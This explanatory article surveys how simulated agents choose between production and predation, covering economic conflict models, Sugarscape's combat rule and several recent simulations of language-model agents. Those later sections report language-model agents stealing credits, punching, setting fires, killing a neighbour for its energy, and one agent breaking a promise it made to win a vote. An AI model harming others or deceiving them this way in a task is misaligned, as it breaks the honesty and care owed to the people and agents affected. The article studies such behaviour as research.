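# Theft and violence as ways of getting resources in simulated agent economies

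## Working or taking: the choice an agent faces

A simulated agent economy is a computer model in which separate decision-makers, called agents, obtain, consume and transfer resources, and in which an agent's holdings today limit what it can do tomorrow. In a small invented example, five agents live on an island. Each eats one unit of food a day, and the program deletes any agent that has nothing left to eat. Every day, each agent picks one action: farm its plot for two units of food, offer a neighbour a trade, steal from the neighbour's hut, or fight the neighbour for everything in the hut.

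Farming is *production*, which means getting resources by gathering, farming or other work, without taking them from another agent. The theft and the fight for the hut are *predation*, which means taking resources from another agent without its consent, by theft, robbery or killing. Trade is neither, because both sides agree to it and it produces no new resources.

The difference affects how much food the island has in total. If all five agents farm, they grow ten units a day and eat five. If two steal instead, the other three grow six, which still leaves a surplus of one. If three steal, the remaining two grow only four, so the island's stores shrink every day, no matter who holds them. Even then, any one of the thieves may be eating better than the farmers.

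Researchers have given simulated agents versions of this choice since at least Epstein and Axtell's Sugarscape (1996), a grid on which agents compete for food. The question reached the general press in May 2026, when Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* described five simulated towns that had identical rules but ran on different chatbot models. Agents committed no crimes in one town and 683 in another.

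### Consent and the ledger

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, write the bookkeeping of such a world as a single line. Their agents run on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, and hold "energy" in place of food. Without the notation for separate tasks, an agent's balance moves like this:

$$E_{\text{tomorrow}} = \max(0,\; E_{\text{today}} - \text{costs} + \text{pay for work} + \text{received} - \text{given})$$

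An agent starts with 38 units. It pays 3 units a day to stay in the simulation and 0.08 for each call to its language model, and it can earn 14, 22 or 34 units by solving a cybersecurity puzzle. An agent that earned nothing would run out of units by day 13 of 25, or slightly sooner depending on how many calls it made.

When the line is summed over all agents, the last two terms cancel, because every unit one agent receives is a unit another gave. Only work raises the total. Zhang and Shang permit only voluntary transfers, but a theft would enter the sum in the same place as a gift, since in both cases, say, five units leave one balance and are added to another. The ledger alone doesn't show which occurred, because whether a transfer is predation depends on who decided on it.

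It is usually easy to tell whether an act counts as taking, but some cases are awkward. In *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), nine agents can farm, trade, rob or donate in a world similar to the island. The victim of a robbery may resist or concede. If it concedes, the robber may take its food or land from then on, and should protect it from other robbers in return. The victim has in a way agreed to the later takings, but it did so during a robbery, so its consent hardly seems a reason to call them something else. They also fit the paper's definition of robbery, which is any attempt to seize food or land without offering compensation.

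Taxes do not count as predation. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) lets agents redistribute credits by a 70 per cent vote. An outvoted agent may lose credits against its will, but nobody has stolen, robbed or killed.

### Where the behaviour comes from

Three kinds of agent appear in this research, and the same theft has a different explanation in each.

A *programmed agent* follows rules that the modeller wrote in advance. On the island, the rule might be to steal if your store is below two units and your neighbour holds more, and otherwise to farm. Theft in a famine then follows directly from the two-unit threshold. *Agent based simulations visualize Adam Smith's invisible hand* (2015) describes an economy in which agents work, save and trade by written rules, and the code deletes agents with zero wealth at each time step. The modeller can still be surprised by what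 happens across the population, such as who ends up rich, whether the population survives, and how far theft spreads once a few agents begin.

For a *trained agent*, the modeller writes a reward, such as one point for each unit of food eaten, rather than a rule about stealing. The agent then learns how to act through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error for a numerical reward. It starts by acting more or less at random, and whenever reward follows an action, the learning algorithm makes that action more likely in similar situations. After many simulated days, the agent has a *policy*, a mapping from what it observes to what it does. If theft yields more reward than farming in lean seasons, and training went on long enough for the agent to learn this, it steals in those seasons. The behaviour therefore comes from the reward, the island, and the other agents that were learning alongside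 it.

A *language-model agent* reads a text description of its situation and writes down an action. Nobody has rewarded it for eating on this particular island. Its behaviour comes from the human writing it was trained on, whatever its developer did afterwards to make it helpful and law-abiding, and the experimenter's prompt. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, attribute its behaviour mainly to the writing. They argue that people reason about survival all the time when they write about decisions, and that a model that learns to predict such text picks up the reasoning. This is a plausible conjecture, but their experiments compare finished models without varying the training text, so they cannot confirm it.

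Being robbed during training slightly changes a trained agent's policy, whereas a language-model agent in these simulations keeps only a written note of the robbery. Masumori and Ikegami's agents carry notes from their last three steps. Those of Dai and colleagues remember the last thirty actions in which they took part, so an agent forgets a robbery older than that even though it still lacks the stolen land.

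Dai and colleagues drew numbers for each agent's aggressiveness, covetousness and strength, and described the agents' drives in the prompt. A language model makes these agents' decisions, but the modellers set part of their temperament, much as they would for programmed agents.

### Three meanings of scarcity

Scarcity means too few resources to meet all agents' needs, but authors use the word for at least three situations. The first is *low supply*, as when a drought halves every harvest. The second is *low holdings*, as when an agent's store has burnt down while its neighbours' huts are full. The third is a *threat of death*, as when a rule deletes any agent with nothing to eat. The modeller could remove this threat without changing the harvest, for instance by letting hungry agents sleep until somebody feeds them.

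In the simulation by Dai and colleagues, agents start with little food but can usually grow more than they need. Each agent begins with 2 units of food and 10 of land and eats 1 unit of food a day, which Dai and colleagues call a natural state of scarcity. A day of farming yields the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. With 10 units of land, the harvest averages 5 units of food, five times what the agent eats, and falls short of a day's needs only one time in ten. Because food is ample as long as the agents farm, robbery in this simulation needs some explanation other than a shortage of food.

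At the opposite extreme, Masumori and Ikegami ran a test in which they placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent uses 1 unit per step if it stays put and 2 if it moves, so it can live for about twenty steps sitting still or about ten walking. It can also kill its neighbour and take the neighbour's energy, which would extend its life by at most another twenty steps or so. The test can show that an agent attacks under these conditions, but not whether it does so because there is no food, because its own energy is limited or because it faces death.

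Zhang and Shang tried to separate the need to survive from the competition for work, in simulated worlds without theft. Six agents compete for three paid puzzles a day, and in most of the worlds an agent whose energy reaches zero drops out. In four worlds, running out of energy had no effect, though balances were still displayed and agents could still transfer energy. Those worlds had 1 transfer, compared with 41 in the matched ordinary worlds, and no gifts that kept a struggling agent going, compared with 12. Agents still competed for work, with 36 promises of access to puzzles and 89 contested elections for allocator.

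Zhang and Shang conclude that when survival is not at stake, the agents' politics shifts from sustaining one another to controlling scarce work. But nearly all of the fall in transfers happened in the two worlds that ran on GPT, and all of the rise in promises happened in the two that ran on DeepSeek, so the shift may be two separate reactions by two model families. The agents also had reason to stop giving energy away once it was symbolic, because it was then worthless. It is harder to explain why they kept competing for puzzles that rewarded them with it, and this is better evidence that competition can continue without the threat of death.

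### Fighting for food and fighting for other reasons

Violence on the island can have other purposes than taking resources. An agent may hit a thief to protect its own store of food, hit him the next day in revenge, or hit a bystander to look strong. None of these attacks brings in food, but a simulation that totals "attacks" will count them together with robberies.

The tools that Akkil and colleagues gave their agents serve different purposes. Stealing credits is a way of getting resources. Punching moves no credits, but the prompt lists it among the ways to replenish a need labelled "Influence", with a warning that physical violence is criminal. Setting fire to a building closes it for four hours and earns the arsonist nothing; the tool's description mentions "destruction, revenge, or chaos". In one logged exchange, an agent punched another, who punched back within the same minute, and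 a little over an hour later a third agent stole credits from the second. Of these three crimes, only the theft took resources from another agent.

A single act can serve several purposes. In the world of Dai and colleagues, the winner of a fight over a robbery gains social position as well as the food or land, and the prompts give the agents a desire for glory. One of Masumori and Ikegami's agents wrote that it attacked because its energy was critically low and the other agent had already attacked it. The prize for an attack in their world is always the victim's energy, so hunger and retaliation can't be distinguished by counting attacks.

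*Recorded crime* means only an act that a particular simulation counts as a violation, and the counting rules vary considerably between simulations.

| Simulation | Production | Predation on offer | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | farming one's land | robbing another agent of food or land | every attempted robbery, as a share of all actions |
| Masumori and Ikegami, two-agent test | none, since there is no food | killing the neighbour for its energy | the share of trials with an attack |
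| Akkil and colleagues | pitching achievements for grants that other agents vote on | stealing up to 10 credits | successful thefts, punches and arson |

Suppose an agent attempts ten robberies and succeeds in three. The first rule in the table gives a count of ten robberies, and the last gives three crimes. If the agent then lands five punches, the last count rises to eight, but the first stays at ten because it doesn't include punches. Threats don't raise either count. Akkil and colleagues list intimidation among their conflict tools but leave it out of the crime count.

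### In what sense predation emerges

Authors often write that theft or killing "emerged" in their simulation, which can mean three things. The behaviour was *uncommanded* if no rule required it, *unprompted* if no instruction suggested it either, and *unlisted* if it was not even among the available actions and the agent put it together from other moves. An island agent that can only walk and eat shows unlisted behaviour if it learns to stand on the one path to the field, so that its neighbours go hungry while it eats.

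A programmed agent with a written combat rule fails the weakest of these tests, whatever patterns emerge in the population. Trained agents and language-model agents generally pass it. A trained agent reads no instructions, so the question is whether its reward suggested the behaviour. Giving it points for hitting others suggests hitting as much as a written instruction would.

With language-model agents, the dispute is mostly about prompting. Masumori and Ikegami correctly stress that their prompt states no survival goal. But in the same prompt they tell each agent that it can "attack and kill other agents" in view "to get their energy", and the form it fills in at every step has an optional line for naming a victim. In preliminary trials they changed the wording to "attack and eliminate" or plain "attack" and saw similar behaviour, which suggests that the word "kill" was not responsible,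 but the agents still had the option to attack. However, the form also has a line for sharing energy, and different models given the same form chose differently between the two, so the form cannot be the whole cause.

The prompts in *Emergence World* describe theft as illegal and risky, but the intelligence specialist's role description includes the words "Take what you can". The specialist is not ordered to steal, but it would be a stretch to call any theft it commits unprompted. The conflict mediator is told to use "physical confrontations" to create real stakes.

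Agents rarely invent their own ways to steal or attack, because nearly every simulation of the subject already includes theft or attack as an available action. Akkil and colleagues did let their agents write new tools in code and add them to the world, and across all five towns the agents registered two, both minor aids to governance. But each new tool first needed a 70 per cent vote, so an agent that invented a better way to rob others would have needed support from its potential victims.

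Zhang and Shang report the closest case to agents taking resources without a listed action for it. Their agents had no way to steal, but one that was running for the post that hands out paid puzzles offered another a puzzle in exchange for its vote. It won, gave all three puzzles to other agents, and later admitted to the agent it had passed over that it had broken its promise. By the paper's strict criteria, this happened twice in 24 worlds. It does not count as predation as defined above, because no energy was taken from the cheated agent's balance, though the agent did lose a chance to earn.

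## What economists worked out first: crime, fighting and output

An island agent that steals gives up a day of farming, whether or not anyone catches it. In the theory of crime set out in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968), a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in elsewhere. Thieves and farmers may therefore want the same things but act differently because they face different costs and benefits.

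For an agent that cares only about its average gain, the rule says to steal when

$$\text{chance of success} \times \text{haul} \;-\; \text{chance of capture} \times \text{penalty} \;>\; \text{return to work}$$

Suppose an agent can produce 2 units of food from a day of farming or try to steal the 5 units in a neighbour's hut. Theft succeeds six times in ten. The other four times, the neighbour catches the agent, which gets nothing and loses 2 units as a penalty. Theft then yields 3 units minus 0.8, or 2.2 on average, so the agent steals. A penalty of 3 units would lower the average to 1.8, and the agent would farm instead. It would also farm if the harvest rose to 2.5 units and the penalty stayed at 2.

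A drought can push this agent toward theft or away from it. If it halves the harvest but leaves the huts full, farming yields 1 unit and theft still yields 2.2, so the agent has more reason to steal. If it lasts long enough to halve the stores as well, theft yields 1.5 minus 0.8, or 0.7, which is less than farming's 1 unit. The agent then stops stealing, even though it is poorer, because the haul has shrunk while the penalty is still 0.8.

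Becker's full version replaces average gains with utilities, so attitudes to risk matter. A fine of 2 units that falls on four thieves in ten takes the same amount on average as a fine of 8 that falls on one in ten. The rare, heavy fine is the stronger deterrent for an agent that dislikes risk and the weaker one for an agent that likes it. Becker cites two studies of seven American felonies in which the chance of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the size of the punishment did, and he infers that offenders on balance prefer risk. That inference depends on the model, because offenders who gave little thought to the size of a distant punishment would produce the same pattern.

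He also explains why theft makes a society poorer even though the theft itself only moves units from one balance to another. If thieves compete, they keep putting time and tools into theft until these are worth about as much as what they steal. The value of stolen goods is then a rough measure of the resources used to steal them.

In Becker's model, a thief takes the harvest, the haul and the chance of success as given. But with only five agents, all three depend on what the others do. Thieves live off what farmers grow, and a farmer who expects thieves may spend the day guarding the hut instead of farming. Economists therefore needed a model in which every agent decides at the same time how much to work and how much to fight.

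### Dividing effort between work and fighting

In some economic models of conflict, each agent divides a stock of resources, such as labour and land, between producing and fighting, and the fighting determines who gets the output. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, trace these models back to Haavelmo in 1954 and credit Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman with reviving them decades later.

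A *contest success function* turns effort into results. It is a formula that gives each side's share of a prize, or its chance of winning the whole prize, from the effort each side puts into fighting. In the most common version, agent 1 gets

$$p_1 = \frac{f_1^m}{f_1^m + f_2^m}$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two efforts. The number $m$, often called decisiveness, sets how much an advantage in effort counts. If one agent fights with 60 units and the other with 40, the stronger side gets 55 per cent when $m$ is 0.5, 60 per cent when it is 1 and 77 per cent when it is 3. A low $m$ describes a fight with a lot of luck in it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions in 2006, so the value of $m$ in the models is an assumption.

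In the simplest case, two agents hold $R$ units each. A unit of work yields a unit of output, and all output goes into one pile that the two then fight over. Agent 1's expected income is its share times the pile:

$$V_1 = \frac{f_1^m}{f_1^m + f_2^m}\,(2R - f_1 - f_2)$$

One more unit of fighting raises agent 1's share of the pile, but it also makes the pile one unit smaller, and agent 1 bears its own share of that loss. It does best where the two effects balance:

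$$\frac{m f_1^{m-1} f_2^m}{(f_1^m + f_2^m)^2}\,(2R - f_1 - f_2) = \frac{f_1^m}{f_1^m + f_2^m}$$

The agents are identical, so we can look for a solution in which both choose the same effort $f$. The first fraction then becomes $m/4f$, the pile is $2(R-f)$ and the share on the right is one half:

$$\frac{m}{4f} \cdot 2(R - f) = \frac{1}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad m(R-f) = f \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \frac{mR}{1+m}$$

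With $R = 100$ and $m = 1$, each agent puts 50 units into fighting and 50 into work. Together they produce 100 instead of the 200 they could have produced, and each ends up with 50. This is an equilibrium because neither agent can do better by changing its own choice alone. If one cut its fighting to 40, it would get 40/90 of a total output of 110, or 48.9. If it raised its fighting to 60, it would get 60/110 of a total output of 90, or 49.1.

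Both agents would be better off if neither fought, because each would then have 100. But if one spent nothing on fighting, the other could spend a single unit and take the entire pile of 199. If both promised to spend only 10 units on fighting, each would get 90, but an agent that secretly spent 35 would get about 121. Resources are wasted because no one enforces promises, and the waste grows as fights become more decisive. Each agent spends a third of its resources on fighting when $m$ is 0.5, and two thirds when $m$ is 2.

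### Poverty shared equally

The fraction of resources that goes into fighting is $m/(1+m)$, which does not depend on $R$. When $m = 1$, each agent puts 5 units into fighting if both have 10, and 50 if both have 100. Making everyone equally poor does not raise predation in this model, because it reduces the output to be won and the output an agent gives up by fighting in the same proportion. Worse land does not change the fraction either. If a unit of work yields half as much for both agents, both quantities halve, and each agent still fights with half its resources.

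This result depends partly on the formula. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, objected that the usual version rules out peace in advance, since an agent that spends nothing on fighting loses everything to an opponent that spends a crumb. In real conflicts the loser often keeps something. It may have somewhere to hide, and the winner gets tired or cannot find all the spoils. He proposed a formula in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio:

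$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(f_2 - f_1)}}$$

Here $k$ measures how much a given difference counts. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, $k$ is 0.04 and two agents compete for a fixed prize worth 100. In one equilibrium, both spend nothing and take half each. In another example, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more spends about 66, and the other spends nothing but still keeps about 7 per cent of the prize. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, later analysed the model in full and sorted its equilibria into peace, submission, insurgency and war.

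Hirshleifer's formula also works in the model with production. The same balancing of gain and loss gives $f = R - 1/k$, or no fighting when $R$ is below $1/k$. With $k = 0.04$, that limit is 25, so two agents with 100 units each spend 75 on fighting, while two agents with 20 each don't fight. Equal poverty therefore lowers the share of resources spent on fighting under Hirshleifer's formula and leaves it unchanged under the other.

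Some evidence from real countries points the same way. *Vote or fight*, a study of civil conflict and voting since 1815, finds that a country's income relative to the richest economies matters for fighting, and that its absolute income does not play the same role. This is only loosely comparable, since civil wars are fought within a country and the study's measure compares one country with others.

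### When shortage does lead to fighting

For a bad harvest to increase fighting, there has to be something worth taking that the bad harvest has not touched. Suppose each agent in the simple model also has $S$ units of food in store, and the stores go to the winner along with the new output. If a unit of work yields $b$ units of food, the same steps as before give

$$f = \frac{m}{1+m}\left(R + \frac{S}{b}\right)$$

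as long as this is no more than $R$. Take $R = 100$, $m = 1$ and stores of 25 each. In a normal year, with $b = 1$, each agent fights with 62.5 units. If the harvest halves, each fights with 75, and if it falls to a quarter, each fights with all 100 and nobody farms. The old stores are as attractive as ever, while the work that an agent gives up to fight for them is worth less and less. Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent test is the extreme case, in which work yields nothing.

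*Unequal holdings* give the poorer agent reason to put a larger share of what it has into fighting. Suppose one agent has 140 units and the other 60, with $m = 1$ and no stores. They fight over their combined output, and each unit either agent puts into fighting reduces that output by one unit, so both put in 50. That is 36 per cent of the rich agent's holdings and 83 per cent of the poor agent's. They then split the remaining output evenly and get 50 each. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) named this pattern, in which poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones.

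Inequality changes who does the fighting in the example, but the total is still 100 units, as it was when the agents were equal. The poor agent is also worse off than in peace, when it would have had 60 units. With a wider gap, the poor agent can gain from fighting. If the agents have 180 and 20 units, the poor one fights with all 20, the rich one fights with about 43, and the poor one gets about 43 units of food. It could never have produced more than 20 by working, so it has no reason to want a truce that lets each side keep its own harvest.

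The paradox weakens as fights become more decisive. If two agents hold 140 and 60, the richer one starts with 70 per cent of the total. It gets only 50 per cent of the pile when $m$ is 1, 55 per cent when $m$ is 2, and almost 90 per cent when $m$ is 10. Hirshleifer writes in his abstract that the richer side gains in relative terms only when conflict is decisive enough. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that the result need not hold when output depends on the agents' work in more complicated ways than simple addition.

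A difference in *skill at work* has a similar effect. Give both agents 100 units again, but let one of them farm land that yields only a quarter as much. With $m = 1$, the agent on good land fights with about 42 units and the agent on bad land with about 83. The agent on bad land wins two thirds of the output and ends up with 42 units of food, while the other gets 21. If neither fought and each kept its own harvest, the agent on bad land would have 25 units and the other 100. The agent on bad land fights more because it gives up little food by leaving its field. A drought that ruins some fields and spares others can therefore produce predators where an even drought would not.

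Skaperdas reached a related conclusion in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (1992): other things equal, an agent's power falls as the market value of its resources rises. But he also found that conflict is not inevitable, even when agents meet only once, and that cooperation can coexist with one agent dominating the other. Crime counts from a simulation can therefore miss domination, because a world with no robberies may still contain an agent that the others are afraid to refuse.

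The level of $R$ does matter if there is a *survival limit*, a minimum each agent needs to live. In the symmetric model each agent ends up with $R/(1+m)$. Suppose the limit is 40 units and $m$ is 1. Two agents with 100 each get 50 and survive. Two agents with 60 each get 30 and starve, although they put the same fraction of their resources into fighting as the richer pair and both would have lived if they had only farmed. Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) models a world where agents seize and defend resources with no authority above them. In the model, such an order lasts only if fights are not too decisive and incomes stay above the minimum needed to live. Otherwise it gives way to something else, such as a hierarchy.

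Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, disputes this for groups. Hirshleifer treated each side as a single actor. When each member of a group has their own interest in how much to contribute, Hausken finds that production and fighting can continue side by side even if fights are decisive and income requirements are strict. These results don't show whether an individual whose income is close to the minimum it needs to live on will steal more. It may, since a safe harvest below that minimum is worth nothing to it.

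### Fences and fines

In the simple model, the same effort is used for both attack and defence. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, separate offensive weapons from fortifications and ask when property can be fully secure, with nobody spending on weapons.

A small example shows how this can happen. A farmer and a neighbour each have 100 units of effort, and each unit used for farming produces one unit of food. The farmer builds a fence first and farms with whatever is left. The neighbour then decides how much effort $s$ to put into stealing the crop instead of farming its own field, which is safe from theft. If the fence takes $d$ units and each of them counts for four units of the thief's effort, the thief gets $s/(s+4d)$ of the crop. With a fence of 20 units, the crop is 80. Putting one unit of effort into stealing would get the neighbour 1/81 of the crop, or 0.99 units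 of food, which is slightly less than it could have grown, so it farms. The farmer keeps all 80 units, the neighbour grows 100, and the fence has reduced the island's output by 20 units.

If the fence is weak, the farmer does better to accept some theft. When a unit of fence counts for only half as much as a unit of the thief's effort, full security would take two thirds of the farmer's resources and leave it with 33 units of food. Spending 50 units of resources on the fence leaves it with about 35, even though the thief then spends about 10 units of effort and takes about 15 units of food. In this example, property is fully secure only if the defences are effective and in place before the thief decides.

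Violence may also destroy part of what the agents are fighting over. Many models, including Grossman and Kim's, treat this as a fixed loss, which does not deter fighting in the symmetric case. If fighting always destroys a fifth of the pile, both agents still fight with 50 units and each ends up with 40 instead of 50. *The Costs of Conflict* criticises the assumption of a fixed loss because it makes a fight with fists as destructive as one with tanks. If heavier fighting destroyed more, each agent would have a reason to fight less.

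Punishment gives agents that reason directly. Suppose an authority in the symmetric model fines each agent half a unit of food for every unit the agent spends on fighting. With $R = 100$ and $m = 1$, each agent then spends 33 units on fighting instead of 50, and total output rises from 100 to 133. If the authority destroys the food it collects, each agent is left with 50, the same as without punishment. If it gives each agent's fine to the other, each ends up with 67. Becker draws the same distinction for real punishments. A fine costs society little because somebody receives the money, while a prison sentence hurts the prisoner and costs everyone else money.

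Catching offenders is also expensive. Becker shows that if offenders are indifferent to risk or dislike it, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those very severely. Poverty limits this policy, at least when the punishment is a fine. In the first example, a penalty of 3 units was enough to make theft worse than farming. But an agent with only 1 unit in its hut can lose at most 1, so theft brings it 3 minus 0.4, or 2.6 units on average, and it steals where an agent with a full hut would farm.

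## Programmed agents: combat in Sugarscape and the norm of possession

Sugarscape is a grid of sites where agents gather sugar, live on it and die when they run out. Epstein and Axtell (1996), in *Growing Artificial Societies*, used it to see which social patterns a few simple rules can produce. Every agent follows the same programmed rules each turn, including one that determines when it kills. Agents in the economic models instead work out a best reply to their opponents.

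Each site holds sugar, which grows back a little each turn up to a maximum. An agent has a store of sugar, a *metabolism* (the amount it burns per turn) and a *vision* (how many sites it can see to the north, south, east and west). In the basic version, it moves each turn to the free site in view with the most sugar and takes all of it. The program removes an agent whose store reaches zero. The stores start out fairly even but become very unequal, and the richest agents tend to have sharp vision, a low metabolism, a good birthplace and a long life. This inequality matters for combat because a Sugarscape agent never attacks anyone richer than itself.

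### The combat rule

Kehoe (2015), in *The Specification of Sugarscape*, rewrote the book's rules in formal notation and describes combat as an extension of movement: an agent may now also move onto a site where somebody else is standing, which kills the occupant. Each agent belongs to a red or a blue tribe, depending on whether ones or zeros are in the majority in a string of cultural tags that its neighbours can change. On its turn, an agent does the following:

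1. It looks as far as its vision reaches in the four directions.
2. It rules out sites where a member of its own tribe stands, or a richer member of the other tribe.
3. It works out the reward at each remaining site.
4. It rules out sites where it would be open to retaliation.
5. It moves to the site with the highest reward, or the nearest if several tie, and takes the reward.

The reward is

$$\text{reward} = \text{sugar on the site} + \min(\alpha,\ \text{occupant's store})$$

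where $\alpha$ is a cap on what a killer can take from its victim. Suppose a red agent with 30 units sees a free site with 4 units of sugar and a blue agent with a store of 12 standing on a site with 1. If the cap is 10, killing the blue agent brings 11 units, so the red agent kills. If the cap is 2, killing brings only 3 units, and the red agent gathers instead. In Kehoe's version, whatever the killer can't take disappears with the victim, so a killing under the low cap would destroy 10 units.

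To check for retaliation, the agent compares the store it would have after the move with the stores of other-tribe agents near the new site. Suppose a second blue agent, with 42 units, stands near the first. Under a cap of 10, the red agent would end up with 41 units, less than the second blue agent has, so it stays away. With no cap, it would end up with 43, so it attacks. A higher cap therefore makes killing more profitable and safer.

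Kehoe found that the book's rule does not make clear whether an agent should look for avengers from its current site or its destination, so he assumed the destination. Read literally, the rule also applies this check to empty sites, so a poor agent gives up free sugar whenever a rich stranger is near it. The poor agent goes hungry even though nobody is attacked, which resembles the domination without robbery that Skaperdas described.

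Under this rule, low supply increases predation, as it does in the economic models when stores are untouched. With a cap of 2, the red agent in the example prefers the free site as long as the site holds 4 units. If a drought cuts that to 2 and leaves the blue agent's store alone, the red agent kills because killing yields more. Low holdings reduce predation, because an agent can only attack those that have no more than it does. An agent with 3 units left and a metabolism of 2 is about to starve, but the number of meals it has left does not affect its choice. Hirshleifer's paradox of power does not hold in Sugarscape, where the poor are mostly prey.

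Epstein and Axtell expected combat to intensify when pollution drives agents from one region into another, and concluded that environmental damage can have serious security implications. The net effect of crowding on combat depends on the settings. Crowding puts more possible victims in view and leaves less free sugar for each agent, but it also puts more rich strangers within reach of each site, so the retaliation check rules out more attacks.

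The settings are hard to recover. Moore (1999), in *Artificial Societies*, notes that Epstein and Axtell obtained different patterns of combat by changing the agents' attributes and rules, but did not say which attributes. Kremer-Herman and Gupta (2023), in *Replacing Sugarscape*, rebuilt the whole model and concluded that nobody can know the starting configuration of any particular run in the book. Two well-known reimplementations, in NetLogo and MASON, leave out combat. The rule itself suggests how the cap affects the tribes. Without a cap, each killing lets the killer attack richer victims and leaves it less exposed to revenge, so a tribe that gets ahead should tend to stay ahead. Under a low cap, a killing adds little to the killer's store, so early luck should matter less.

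### Trade as a separate rule

Trade needs a second resource, which Epstein and Axtell called spice. Agents consume both, so one with 20 units of sugar and 2 of spice would give up some sugar for more spice. After moving, an agent can trade with the agents on adjacent sites. Each agent works out how much sugar a unit of spice is worth to it, then they bargain over a price and swap if both gain. They repeat this until no swap would benefit both.

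Epstein and Axtell found that trade lets the land support more agents and makes wealth more unequal. The finding on inequality is perhaps more reliable than the one on population. Kremer-Herman and Gupta put the population gain from trade and lending in Epstein and Axtell's book at 10 to 25 per cent, but they could not find a random starting point that reproduced that gain.

A Sugarscape agent chooses between gathering and killing, taking whichever brings more sugar that turn, but no agent in the book chooses between combat and trade. The modeller picks the rules for each run, and, as Kehoe points out, some of them cannot run together. Even if a modeller switched on both combat and trade, combat would govern where an agent moves and trade what it does with its neighbours afterwards, so the agent would never compare the two. A red agent next to a poorer blue agent with plenty of spice would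 count the blue agent's store as loot, but would put no value on later trades with it.

### Finders keepers

Sugarscape agents do not attack their own tribe, but they have no norm that sugar belongs to whoever found it. Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi tested such a norm in 1995, with agents that look for food and may attack others who are eating. *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance* (Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci, 1998) returned to the question. The agents' strength depends on the food they get, and they follow one of three rules about attacking. *Blind* agents attack without restraint, *strategic* agents do not attack anyone stronger than themselves, and *normative* agents do not attack the food's owner, defined as the agent that found it. *Reproduction of normative agents* (Paolucci and Conte, 1999) states the last two rules in nearly the same words.

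Castelfranchi and colleagues give these figures for the three rules:

| Rule | Attacks | Average strength | Spread of strength between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 9,235 | 4,287 | 1,443 |
| Strategic | 4,634 | 4,727 | 1,775 |
| Normative | 3,018 | 5,585 | 604 |

The strategic rule halves the number of attacks compared with blind aggression and raises average strength by a tenth, but it also makes the population more unequal, probably because it protects only strong agents, which can then eat undisturbed and grow stronger. The norm of possession protects any agent that happens to find food, weak or strong. Under the norm, average strength is 18 per cent higher than under the strategic rule, and the spread of strength is about a third as large. Attacks continue because the norm forbids only attacks on owners.

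Respect for possession makes agents more equal only under some conditions. *Reciprocity, Normative Reputation, and the Development of Mutual Obligation in Gift-Giving Societies* (Younger, 2004) cites a 1999 study by Saam and Harrer in which the benefits of following norms varied with the social structure, and equality improved most where goods were already distributed most evenly. This is plausible, since a rule that protects property also protects any existing inequality in it.

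The norm is also vulnerable to agents that ignore it. Castelfranchi and colleagues mixed agents that followed the norm, called respectful agents, with cheaters. Respectful agents could stop following the norm towards a known cheater, but each had to learn from its own experience who the cheaters were. On average, the cheaters reached a strength of 5,973 and the respectful agents 3,764. When respectful agents told each other whom they had caught cheating, the averages were 4,968 and 4,734, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

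Gossip hardly changed the total number of attacks in this population. The cheaters' attacks fell from 3,142 to 2,417, but the respectful agents' rose from 1,284 to 2,031. The average of the two groups' strengths also hardly changed. Castelfranchi and colleagues therefore describe the effect as a redistribution of the burden of following the norm. In further runs, respectful agents did better in crowded worlds than in roomier ones, but without gossip they did not catch up with the cheaters at any level of crowding.

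Younger reproduced the result in a different model, in which agents are sharers or thieves from birth and thieves rob only agents weaker than themselves. Each run had 30 sharers and 30 thieves and lasted 4,000 steps, and he averaged the results of 100 runs. Communication raised the sharers' strength from −791 to −466 and lowered the thieves' from 901 to 574. The two changes almost cancel, as they did in the earlier model.

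But in these runs a single theft permanently marked an agent as a thief. In Younger's main runs, which lasted ten lifetimes and included births, a thief could restore its reputation, for instance by mating. Agents who thought well of the thief then passed that opinion on. Under these conditions, gossip did not make the sharers stronger, and the thieves stole slightly more often. So gossip protects the victims of theft only if it is accurate about who steals.

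### Hunger, theft and revenge

Hunger plays no part in the choice to attack in Sugarscape, but it does in Younger (2005), in *Violence and Revenge in Egalitarian Societies*. His 100 agents live on a 20 by 20 grid with five sources of food, which together provide enough for 100. An agent's hunger rises by one unit per step, and the agent dies if it exceeds 200. Younger gave each agent random values between 0 and 1 for altruism, $A$, aggression, $G$, and fighting ability, although he kept the fighting ability of females below 0.1. An agent with no food tries to rob another on the same square if

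$$\frac{\text{hunger}}{200} > \max(A,\ 1-G)$$

An agent with an altruism of 0.3 and an aggression of 0.2 starts stealing once its hunger passes 160. With an aggression of 0.5, it would start at 100.

The outcome of an attempted theft depends on which agent is more aggressive and which is the better fighter. A thief that is both gets the food without a fight, and one that is neither gives up. If the thief is more aggressive but fights worse, it dies. If it is less aggressive but fights better, it kills the victim and takes the food. Younger estimates that the four outcomes are equally likely, so the thief gets food in half of all attempts and dies in a quarter.

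In some runs agents also take revenge. They remember who stole from them, share their opinions of other agents when they meet, and think much worse of an agent they have seen kill a member of their group. An agent tries to kill anyone it meets and holds a grudge against, and the better fighter survives. Most revenge starts with a theft or a killing during a theft, though revenge itself is not predation.

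Younger ran each version 20 times for ten lifetimes. When theft was possible but never fatal, the population survived in all 20 runs. It survived in nine runs when fights could be fatal, and in seven when revenge was added. The drop from 20 to nine is far too large to be chance, but the difference between nine and seven could easily be.

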